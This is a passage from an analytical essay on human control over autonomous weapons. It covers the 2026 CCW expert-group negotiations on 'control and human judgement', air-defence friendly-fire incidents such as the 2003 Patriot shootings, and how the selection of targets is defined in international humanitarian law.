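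Norway was "very skeptical" of the reversal and considered the existing phrase a major concession already, but it was willing to accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance of human control. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself. It pointed out that people, and no other actor, would set the area, duration and target profile. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise recommended that the text link "human" to both words.

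The order of the words mattered less than the argument about it might suggest. Pakistan wanted "judgement" first because judgement determines what IHL requires and control makes it effective. Japan agreed that judgement precedes control but supported the version that put "control" first. Both cited the same statement by the African Group. Pakistan's concern about the missing word "human" had more substance, because without that word a state could present a weapon's own software checks as the required control. As Colombia noted, the next sentence of the chair's draft specified that human beings exercise the control, which partly met this concern. But that sentence also contained the words "provided they determine", which raised a harder problem.

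### Is a determination before launch enough?

Pakistan argued that the word "provided" makes the determination enough to satisfy the whole requirement. A state could then decide in good faith and in advance that its use of a weapon would be lawful, and so meet its duty whether or not it could constrain the weapon afterwards. Norway read the words the same way. It accepted that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but not that it always is. Ecuador also said that a prior human evaluation could not be enough by itself.

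Israel objected to the same words because they demanded too much. They might require a human determination for each specific use, which IHL does not require in Israel's view, and which seems to contradict the idea of indirect control. Israel proposed that people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided that the use of laws will comply with applicable IHL". ("Laws" here is the transcript's rendering of LAWS.)

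Israel's version would make the legal outcome the only test. A commander who launched without much thought would pass if her munition happened to strike only an enemy radar, much as Shepherd's hopeless baseball player hits a home run by luck. She might still have broken the separate rules on precautions, but the paragraph would add nothing to those rules. Israel would not see this as a defect, since it considers existing IHL sufficient, but it is one if the paragraph is supposed to specify how people stay in control of weapons that choose their own targets.

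Ireland proposed an alternative that several delegations quoted or described during the afternoon. Under this proposal, control could be direct or indirect, and constant direct control would not be necessary. In either case, people would have to make the judgement that the law requires and, "throughout the operation of the system", "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment".

Ireland had explained the underlying concern the day before, while discussing the definition of these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. In the radar example, the commander may have good intelligence at launch that the only radar in the box stands in open country, but ninety minutes later another switches on beside a block of flats. Her determination was correct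 when she made it, but the situation has since changed.

Singapore replied that Ireland's wording seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy and is impossible in practice. It gave the example of air defence, where incoming threats may arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. Finland said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. It would have accepted Ireland's text without the words "throughout the operation of the system".

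The objection is strong against a requirement that people be able to intervene at every instant. No weapon would meet that requirement, since nobody can call back a bullet. But the objection is weaker against Ireland's concern about long operations. A ship's crew may leave an air-defence gun in automatic mode for several hours, and each engagement may take a few seconds. The crew can't reconsider a particular shot, but they can act on a new judgement between engagements, for example by switching the gun off if an airliner strays towards the ship.

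Finland also observed that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack at any point in the authorised operation. This could save lives. But if the munition breaks off its attack when the radar goes silent, it is applying a judgement that someone made at the design stage. Its ability to abort does not help a commander who learns something the designers did not provide for.

Norway read the Irish wording to mean that if the law requires people to make a judgement at a certain point, they must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. It denied that the wording called for constant direct control. It offered an amended text that explicitly mentioned reassessment when circumstances change. Norway based this on the duty of constant care in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol.

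This works well for the air-defence case. The crew judge the situation when they put the gun into automatic mode and again whenever they receive new information, and they can act on those judgements. They have no time for a fresh judgement in the final seconds of an engagement, so the law can hardly require one.

The munition without a link is a harder case, because the duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend an attack arises only once a reason to do so becomes apparent. If the munition sends back no data and no drone is watching, such a reason may never become apparent to anyone. A state could then argue that the law never required a second judgement, and that Norway's condition is met. On that reading, the condition would be easier to meet with weapons that give their users less information.

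Norway can avoid this result only if constant care includes a duty to stay informed, or to avoid weapons and missions that make staying informed impossible. There is a reasonable case for this, since the same article requires people to do everything feasible to verify targets, and they could hardly meet that standard by choosing not to look. But states that accept Norway's reading of "capacity" may still disagree about how much information the duty requires them to seek. The amount may also depend on the length of the mission, since an assessment is less likely to go out of date in three minutes than in two hours.

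The American proposals partly matched Ireland's. The United States said it appreciated the concern about long gaps between a person's judgement and a weapon's effects, and suggested listing measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor and intervene. It qualified these with "to the extent feasible", because intervention is sometimes impossible. The qualification does not settle what a commander must do in those cases. On one interpretation, she may proceed once she has taken the precautions that remain available. On the other, she must choose a weapon or a mission that lets her intervene, or shorten the mission so that her initial judgement remains reliable throughout.

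### Care and capacity

Pakistan thought its position was closer to that of the United States than it might appear, because both spoke of people giving effect to their judgement. It argued that they differed over how much this requires. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is "an ability to act". If careful conduct were enough, a diligent commander would have done her duty even if nobody could have constrained the weapon.

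A person's care depends on what she did with the information and time she had, while her capacity depends on the weapon and the conditions of its use, including whether the link works, whether anyone is watching and how long the munition flies. A commander might spend a week studying the area, consult a lawyer and choose the smallest practical search box, then launch the version without a link. She has taken great care but has no capacity to act on anything she learns after launch. An operator who has a working link and a clear picture but ignores them has that capacity and takes no care.

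A duty of care can sometimes exclude a weapon, because care extends to the choice of weapon. If both versions of the munition are available and would destroy the radar equally well, a careful commander has a reason to choose the one with a link. If the effects are too uncertain, care may require her not to launch at all. But what care requires depends on the options a person has. If her armed forces bought only the version without a link, she can be as careful as possible and still be unable to stop a bad strike. A capacity requirement would apply to the earlier decision to buy that version.

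A strict requirement that people be able to intervene could rule out autonomous weapons for the missions they were bought for, because an enemy may jam the link and armed forces may want these weapons precisely for places where links fail. The air-defence debate touched on this problem only indirectly. Pakistan's own position is less strict. It counted limits on area and duration and the choice of target profile as control measures, alongside the ability to deactivate the weapon. A commander can therefore build some capacity for control into the mission before launch. Those limits carry out the judgement she made when she set them, but Pakistan's distinction leaves open how far they can replace the ability to act on a later judgement.

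The United States found the draft too weak in another respect. One listed measure required that those responsible for a weapon "can" limit its effects. The American delegation objected that being able to limit effects is not enough for compliance, and that people must actually limit them where the rules require it. The ICRC, which asks for control over a weapon's effects, defended "can" as part of a minimum baseline. The American objection is right as far as it goes, since the ability to limit effects protects nobody unless it is used. It also completes Pakistan's distinction, because a commander needs both the capacity to act on her judgement and care in using that capacity.

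Sri Lanka went furthest in the other direction, calling "indirect" control a critical loophole that lets machines attack without real-time supervision, although it acknowledged practical constraints and welcomed attempts at a compromise. Nigeria accepted both forms of control but wanted the text to specify that neither permits "nominal or ineffective human involvement". Whether human involvement is effective seems the better test, because a person supervising a weapon in real time may contribute nothing, and well-chosen limits can make a real difference to what it strikes without such supervision.

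### The adopted report and the next mandate

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September, in which the paragraph on control and judgement moved from number 36 to number 35. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he thought many delegations could accept the paragraph but some still had concerns, and he reserved it for informal talks that evening. Switzerland called the revised text a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against diluting it further.

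The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's later summary, it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", specifies how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. The report therefore kept the reversed word order and used the description of the law that the United States had proposed on 1 September to replace "international law, in particular IHL". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

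States adopted the words by consensus but did not agree on what they require. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase. Norway and Pakistan had also said that they were not asking for constant direct control, so this part of Türkiye's statement does not conflict with their demand for capacity.

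Türkiye also said in its statement that it accepted the report's "must" clauses only as a reflection of obligations that each state already has. It declined to acknowledge that they express settled customary law, and it is not a party to the First Additional Protocol. Norway bases its argument for reassessment during an operation on Article 57 of that protocol. Two states can therefore join consensus on the same report and disagree about whether a commander ever has to reconsider a strike after launch.

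The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November endorse the agreed elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide how the group should continue. Many governments wanted negotiations to begin. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. After the adoption, Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues.

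The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop" instead.

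Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

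## Control over the weapon system

At its narrowest, a rule on human control could cover only the weapon itself. People control a weapon system when they can make it do what they intend and stop it from doing anything else. This includes steering the weapon, approving its actions, aborting an attack, deactivating the weapon, and preventing it from changing the mission parameters people have set, such as the area, duration and kinds of target.

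A weapon system usually includes more than the munition. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, count the munition, the launcher, the sensors and the communications links as parts of one system. The radar-seeking munition's abort link is therefore as much a part of the weapon as its warhead, and an enemy who jams the link disables part of the weapon.

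Steering, approving, aborting and deactivating are forms of direct control. The ban on changing parameters protects indirect control, because limits set before launch do little to constrain a weapon that can alter them. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS calls on states to ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A munition that found no radar in its 10 km by 10 km box and extended the search to the next valley would clearly violate this. The draft is less clear about a munition that stays in its box but learns to accept slightly different pulse patterns as a match. Each adjustment might be insignificant, but after a hundred of them the munition could attack emitters that the commander never meant to include.

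### The case for controlling the device

A requirement for control over the weapon itself can be tested in a way that a requirement for "control over the conduct of war" cannot. An inspector can check whether a munition has an abort link, how quickly it responds, and what it does when the signal weakens. A ministry could fly fifty munitions over a test range, send each an abort command under jamming, and count how many break off in time.

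States can also apply the requirement before they buy a weapon. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges them to review new weapons for legality. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by the campaigning organisation Article 36, suggests questions about human control for these reviews. Reviewers would ask how long the system may operate, how many times it may apply force, what it reports back, and whether a commander can deactivate it or change its parameters after activation. The American directive on autonomy in weapon systems already contains engineering requirements of this sort. Horowitz and Scharre list several, including safety features in hardware and software, protection against tampering, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

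Control over a device is also easy to assign to a person. An operator sits at a console with a switch, and an investigator can later ask what the operator saw and did.

This kind of control matters more with autonomy because a single fault can be repeated many times. A rifle with a bent barrel misses one shot at a time, and the soldier soon stops using it. An autonomous weapon with a faulty target profile could attack many wrong targets before anyone noticed. Horowitz and Scharre treat this danger as one of three reasons for wanting meaningful control, alongside accountability and moral responsibility. They add that armed forces generally do not want weapons they cannot control, but that some may accept more risk than others to keep up with an enemy.

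The organisation Article 36 points out that testing a weapon system before purchase is not enough on its own, because the system can change afterwards. An armed drone may pass its review as a weapon that a pilot controls directly. If its owners later connect it to a computer that sends it targeting instructions, the weapon system has changed even though the aircraft has not, and it needs another review. New software can have the same effect.

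### Weapons that nobody can steer

Most ordinary weapons would not meet a requirement that people be able to steer or stop them throughout their operation. Nobody steers a shell or an unguided bomb after release, and a pilot who fires a "fire-and-forget" missile cannot call it back.

This was the main objection to the minimum standards that ICRAC proposed in May 2014. Under these standards, a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. Someone must be mentally engaged in the attack and have enough time to deliberate about the target, and there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Scharre's 2014 article *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* replied that a strict reading would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. He found it hard to take a minimum standard seriously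 if vast numbers of weapons that nobody objects to fail to meet it.

Horowitz and Scharre therefore worked in the other direction. They looked at how people use existing weapons, assumed that most of these uses involve meaningful control, and asked what the uses have in common. They arrived at three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
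- Designers and testers have made the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

None of the three requires an abort link. On this account, a pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though sensors and computers supply all her information and a computer guides the missile. She uses her knowledge of how the missile behaves and where it is likely to fail to decide whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre contrast her with someone who just presses a button whenever a light comes on.

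Shells and other old weapons differ from autonomous weapons because they do not choose what they hit. A gun crew chooses a place before firing, and a shell that misses still lands somewhere near it. An autonomous weapon leaves the choice of target open when it is launched. Scharre accepts this distinction and, like the American directive, defines autonomous weapons by it. His argument from old weapons therefore defeats a rule that every weapon must have an abort link, but not a rule that requires one only for weapons that select their own targets, because that rule would exempt catapults and shells.

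That narrower rule must also account for time. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a building selected by a commander, and a school party may arrive there in the meantime. Although the missile does not select its target, the commander would then have good reason to abort the strike. By contrast, at least 30 countries had automatic guns or missiles in 2015 to defend ships, vehicles or bases against sudden attack, according to Horowitz and Scharre. Their engagements may last only seconds, so operators may be able to control the device only with a switch that works between engagements.

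So steering and aborting are not necessary for control in general, although they can be necessary for a particular weapon on a long mission. The three components are a better minimum, but they leave open the hardest question about the radar munition, which is whether the commander who launches it without a link has enough information. She makes a conscious decision, the munition has passed its tests, and she has trained with it. Whether her information is enough depends on what she must judge to be lawful. It may be enough to judge the launch, but it is not enough to judge the strike on a particular radar that nobody has yet detected. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that they have not settled the level at which people must exercise control, and they mention the rules of engagement, the individual attack and the design of the weapon as candidates.

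A second weakness of their method is that it treats the existing use of weapons as a standard, when people may have got used to weapons they do not control very well. The best evidence on this comes from air defence.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its radar tracks objects in the air, its computers classify them, and the operators see the results as icons on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people.

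The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, was coming straight at them. They sent the coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft and received no answer. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and both men in the Tornado died.

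The inquiry listed eight groups of contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning here that it was largely cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

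The Ministry of Defence states that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have held fire, which would probably have saved the aircraft, but they had no reason to. Testing the launch controls before purchase would not have revealed this problem, because the controls worked.

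The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery destroyed on 2 April. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

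The board judged the Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period. The board said the Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. It considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

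If the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties will produce about four false alarms. If the enemy fires nine missiles, roughly three in ten of the missile symbols on the operators' screens will be friendly aircraft. If the enemy instead fires 900 missiles, with the same software and number of sorties, fewer than one symbol in 200 will be false. Trusting the screen would be reckless in the first war but sensible in the second, even though the device is the same. The error rate in this example is invented, but in reality the two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate "unacceptable", and it led a commanding general to ask for a study of human performance in the shootings.

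The operators' training had made it harder for them to notice such errors. According to a July 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". The British inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but in recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

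The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. The changes to displays and training seem more important than another approval step. The operators who fired on the Tornado already had to approve the launch, and they could have made the same mistake at a second step.

### Bode and Watts on air defence

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the Patriot shootings belong to a wider pattern. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world, then examined how people and machines interacted in disasters involving the Patriot and three other systems. Those three, the American Aegis and the Russian-made Buk and Tor-M1, each shot down an airliner.

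In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The decision to fire came four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, thought it was a fighter descending towards them, but according to the Pentagon's investigation, the system showed it climbing. The captain of the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data and did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

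A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. A Buk battery normally includes a command vehicle and a large radar on a separate vehicle, but this launcher was operating alone, so its crew probably could not tell a civilian aircraft from a military one. In January 2020 an Iranian crew that had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said that the operator had sought authorisation but could not reach his superiors, and that he had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

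Bode and Watts conclude from these cases that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision, a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex". The machine does the routine work, so operators get little practice and lose track of the situation. They are still expected to intervene within seconds in the cases that the machine handles badly, without knowing how it reached its conclusion. Bode and Watts quote John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army and wrote CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before such systems use lethal force, but Hawley thought that in practice this might mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

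Of the four cases, only the Patriot is good evidence of automation bias. The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake, believing that the airliner was descending when the display showed it climbing. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the degree of human control, or the crew's operating mode, is uncertain for the Buk and the Tor-M1. The four cases are more alike in that the operators lacked time, a wider picture of the airspace, or both. Bode and Watts also chose disasters, so these cases cannot show how often operators make such mistakes. The cases do show that a person with the power to stop a weapon can still fail to stop it when there is good reason to, in which case their control is at least partly nominal.

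In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both people on board ejected safely. Two decades of work since the Patriot shootings have not removed the danger of such mistakes, though this one does not by itself show that anyone trusted a computer too much.

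Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control at the moment of use. Operators must understand how the system makes its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the information it provides, for instance by checking it against another source. Bode and Watts also assume that operators should be able to abort. Their conditions resemble those of Horowitz and Scharre, who also require knowledge of the weapon and its context, but the two pairs disagree about existing practice. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised air defence among the uses in which people already have meaningful control, and note that such systems have existed for decades without serious questions about their legality. Bode and Watts see this acceptance as the problem, because each upgrade has reduced the operator's role a little further and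 made the reduced role seem normal.

Bode and Watts have the stronger case on air defence. A long period without objections shows that people tolerate a weapon, not that they control it. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the Patriot shootings in a footnote as a real example of a weapon striking the wrong targets when its operators may not be accountable. But their argument still holds for shells and bombs, where far less interferes with the operator's understanding.

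More control over the weapon can also defeat its purpose. After the shootings, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before engaging. Bode and Watts report Hawley's view that this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to request authorisation. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", which acknowledges the difficulty but sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

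### Aborting, deactivating and self-destruction

Armed forces have their own reasons to want a link to a weapon in flight, since it lets them avoid hitting their own troops or wasting an expensive munition. Scharre cites the Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s, which could search a wide area for Soviet ships. The US Navy withdrew it in the 1990s because, officers told him, nobody had really understood how to use it. Crews did not know where to fire unless they knew roughly where the ships were. Later designs gave people a role again. The Harop, the newer version of the Harpy, has an operator who helps select and engage targets.

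Because an enemy may jam the link, somebody has to decide in advance what the weapon will do without it. Scharre writes that a weapon that loses its link remains semi-autonomous if it may attack only fixed targets that a person has already selected, but becomes autonomous, with nobody able to stop it, if it may search for targets or fire in its own defence.

A third possibility is to make the weapon abort whenever it loses contact. The earlier count of matches between intention and outcome suggests that this does not increase control. With an ordinary abort link, six of the eight cases matched, and under jamming the commander could strike but not hold fire. If the weapon aborts on losing contact, she can hold fire under jamming but not strike, so the total is still six. The difference is that the weapon may fail to destroy a radar, rather than kill people she wanted to spare. There is a strong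 moral case for preferring this kind of failure, but the enemy will prefer it too, since a jammer is then enough to defeat the weapon.

Self-destruction and time limits work without a communications link. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS calls on states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Only a command sent after launch can reflect what the commander has learned since then. A timer stops justified attacks as readily as mistaken ones, but it still works when the enemy jams the link or when the operator is asleep or trusts the screen too much.

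UNIDIR raised two doubts about time limits. Operators might reactivate a weapon each time its period ran out, turning several short missions into one long one. And if the weapon is out of contact, for example under the sea, it is hard to verify that it has stopped. Self-destruction addresses both doubts better than self-deactivation, since nobody can reactivate a destroyed munition. But the explosion can itself be dangerous, for example over a town.

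The words "and/or" determine how much the clause rules out. If states had to provide a way of deactivating the weapon after launch, they could not use the version of the commander's munition that has no link. If self-destruction were enough, they could use that version as long as it destroyed itself after two hours. The munition would then satisfy the clause, but if a mobile radar switched on beside a block of flats after ninety minutes, the munition would still strike it, half an hour before the timer ran out.

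## Control over the selection of targets

A rule can require people to control a weapon without requiring them to control what it strikes. A rule could instead require people to control the selection of targets. People have this control when the weapon attacks a target because a person chose that target, and would have attacked a different one, or none, if the person had chosen differently.

### The critical functions

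The vocabulary for describing control over target selection comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its *Autonomous weapon systems technical, military, legal and humanitarian aspects* (2014) reports that, at an expert meeting in March 2014, the ICRC defined autonomous weapons by their "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), published during the first CCW meeting of experts that May, calls the possible absence of human control over these functions the central issue.

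Weapons automate many other tasks, including navigation, communications and checks for their own faults. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the concept of critical functions is meant to separate the automated tasks that raise ethical or legal concerns from those that don't. It makes no moral difference whether a person approved the way a munition adjusts its fins in a gust of wind, but which emitter it dives at may determine who dies. If human control is required only for the critical functions, engineers can still automate the steering.

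Such a requirement applies to both old and new technology. The ICRC (2016) suggested that experience with autonomous weapons already in use could inform the debate about newer ones.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons for keeping people in charge of these functions. Machines may be unable to comply with IHL, their use may leave nobody criminally liable for an unlawful strike, and there is a moral objection to letting machines select people as targets. Human control should therefore act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, ensure that someone can be held accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent.

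But the list of critical functions has kept changing. Sari reports that by 2015 the ICRC used "select" to cover searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. In 2018 the United Kingdom distinguished detecting from selecting. It said the Phalanx could detect a target from parameters that its controller had specified, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. So the Phalanx selects its targets in the ICRC's sense but not in the British one. Two states could therefore both promise human control over selection and disagree about whether the Phalanx meets that promise.

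### Identifying, selecting and engaging

Suppose the commander's radar-seeking munition has been searching its box for an hour when two emitters switch on. Its software then goes through four steps:

1. It detects the emitters, by separating their pulses from background noise.
2. It identifies them, by comparing the pulses with its target profile. Both match.
3. It selects one. The munition has a single warhead, so it follows a rule such as "take the stronger signal".
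4. It engages that one, by diving at it and exploding.

If only one emitter had matched, the munition would have identified and selected it in a single step, because its software allows an attack on any match. Not attacking would still have been possible, but the software would have had no separate step to evaluate that option.

"Identify" is also ambiguous. Sari finds five senses of the word in the expert group's debates, and different people or machines do the identifying in each.

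| Sense of "identify" | In the radar example | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | Pulses stand out from the noise | The munition |
| Match it to a profile | The pulses fit the target profile | The munition |
| Define the kind beforehand | Someone writes the profile | Designers and the commander |
| Recognise the intended target | This is the very radar that someone chose | Nobody, since the commander chose no particular radar |
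| Classify it in law | This is a lawful military objective | People, but only for the kind as a whole |

The expert group ran into this problem in September 2025, when some states wanted to restore "identify" to a draft definition that mentioned only selecting and engaging. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that some understood the word as developing a target profile and others as recognising things that match one. On the first reading, only a weapon that wrote its own profile would count as autonomous, so the commander's munition would not. The ICRC warned that this reading would exclude many autonomous weapons, because they cannot develop their own profiles.

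The group restored "identify" in December 2025 without defining it. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a post in which Sari summarises his argument, recommends dropping the word again and letting "select" include identification. Otherwise a state could take a weapon out of the definition by giving a person a nominal part in one of the functions. The recommendation seems sensible, although "select" is also ambiguous.

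### A kind of target or a particular target

Someone who tells a gardener to pull up all the dandelions selects a kind of plant, and the gardener selects the particular plants. Similarly, a commander can select a kind of target ("any radar of type X in this area") or a particular target ("that radar by the bridge"). People would ordinarily say that she had selected a target in both cases.

A person who launches a munition against radars may intend it to destroy a particular radar, or only some radar or other. She can have the more general intention without knowing where any radar is, which is why she would use a munition that searches.

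She controls what kind of target the munition attacks, because she could have loaded a different profile if she had wanted to attack radars of type Y. But suppose the two emitters are both type X radars, one in open country and the other beside a block of flats, and she would prefer to strike the one in open country. She does not control which of the two the munition strikes, because it will behave the same way whichever she prefers.

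When a person writes the profile and a machine finds the match, the person has selected only a kind of target, and the software has selected the particular radar. McFarland is right that people wrote the criteria the software applies, but criteria that fit two radars equally well don't determine which one is selected. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes this as a human decision to attack that sensors and algorithms carry out without anyone evaluating the sensor data first. That is accurate as long as "decision to attack" isn't taken to mean a decision to attack that particular radar.

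Sari adds that armed forces rarely select a target in a single act, because each stage of the targeting process removes some candidates. In NATO, the process begins when the alliance's governing council approves the sets of targets that staff may consider, and ends when an operator confirms that the object ahead is the one on the list. An autonomous weapon usually takes over only the last stages, so Sari concludes that it does not fully automate either identification or selection.

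At the extreme, a weapon could also choose the kind of target, but Sari considers this unrealistic for now. The most cited case is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel of experts credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but as Sari notes, the panel's account does not establish that the weapon carried out the earlier stages of targeting on board.

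People and software can share the work of selecting a target. In an invented example, the box contains 64 emitters, of which four match the commander's profile. The profile cuts the candidates from 64 to four, which is 4 bits of selection in the terms of requisite variety. The munition then cuts them from four to one, which is 2 bits. By this measure the commander did two thirds of the selecting, but that does not show that she had most of the control.

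How far an operator narrows the set of possible targets matters less than how the remaining targets differ. Suppose she specifies radars as the kind of target, and the munition selects one of four. If all four stand in open desert, she may have no reason to care which one it strikes, and choosing the kind gives her all the control she needs. But if one stands beside a block of flats, she does not control whether the strike endangers the people who live there.

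She can also narrow the kind of target until only one object fits it. If reconnaissance has found one radar in a field, she can shrink the search area to that field and give the munition five minutes to search. Choosing the kind of target then amounts to choosing the individual target, unless the radar leaves or another one arrives. The reverse happens with homing missiles that crews normally fire at a particular target. Sari observes that such a missile becomes more like an autonomous weapon if the crew lets its seeker lock on to any target of a certain class within a search area.

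### Verifying a target in advance

The difference between a kind of target and an individual target matters legally because IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object so classified is the one the weapon will strike. He calls the last part individuation. Even if mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, the vehicle a sensor has detected may be a civilian van rather than a launcher.

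With the Harpy, people classify hostile radars as military objectives, compile a library of their signals and decide how closely a signal must match. The weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and picks out the emitter. Sari's other example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli munition. In one of its modes, software learns before a strike what types of target look like, then compares images from the munition's seeker with what it has learned. This leaves more of the work to the machine, because the features the software uses are only proxies for the legally relevant ones.

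The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations and cannot delegate them to machines. They must therefore be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can verify a particular object before a person or machine has found it, so the machine performs part of the duty after launch. If the law reserved every determination to people, he argues, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

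Sari's argument works for a search over unfamiliar ground, but not in general. If a commander knows that for the next ten minutes the only emitters in a stretch of desert belong to the enemy's air defences, she has verified whichever one the munition finds. The strict limits the ICRC proposes on target types, area and duration could make such knowledge possible.

When the munition flies over an inhabited valley for two hours, she has no such knowledge. Nobody has verified the emitter it finds, unless comparing pulses counts as verification. Even if it does, the pulses show at most what kind of radar it is, not whether people live next to it.

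### "A specific group of targets"

The expert group had to distinguish between a kind of target and an individual target in its definition. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), another article by Sari, the report the group adopted on 4 September 2026 covers systems capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator.

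As in the December draft, a system stays in the class if people set only the parameters of its targets. In the draft of June 2026, the same subparagraph excluded a system if the personnel behind the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets". A state could have taken its weapon out of the class by describing any target profile as a group, since "all type X radars in the valley" is also a group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed adding "specific" before "group", and Nigeria supported this.

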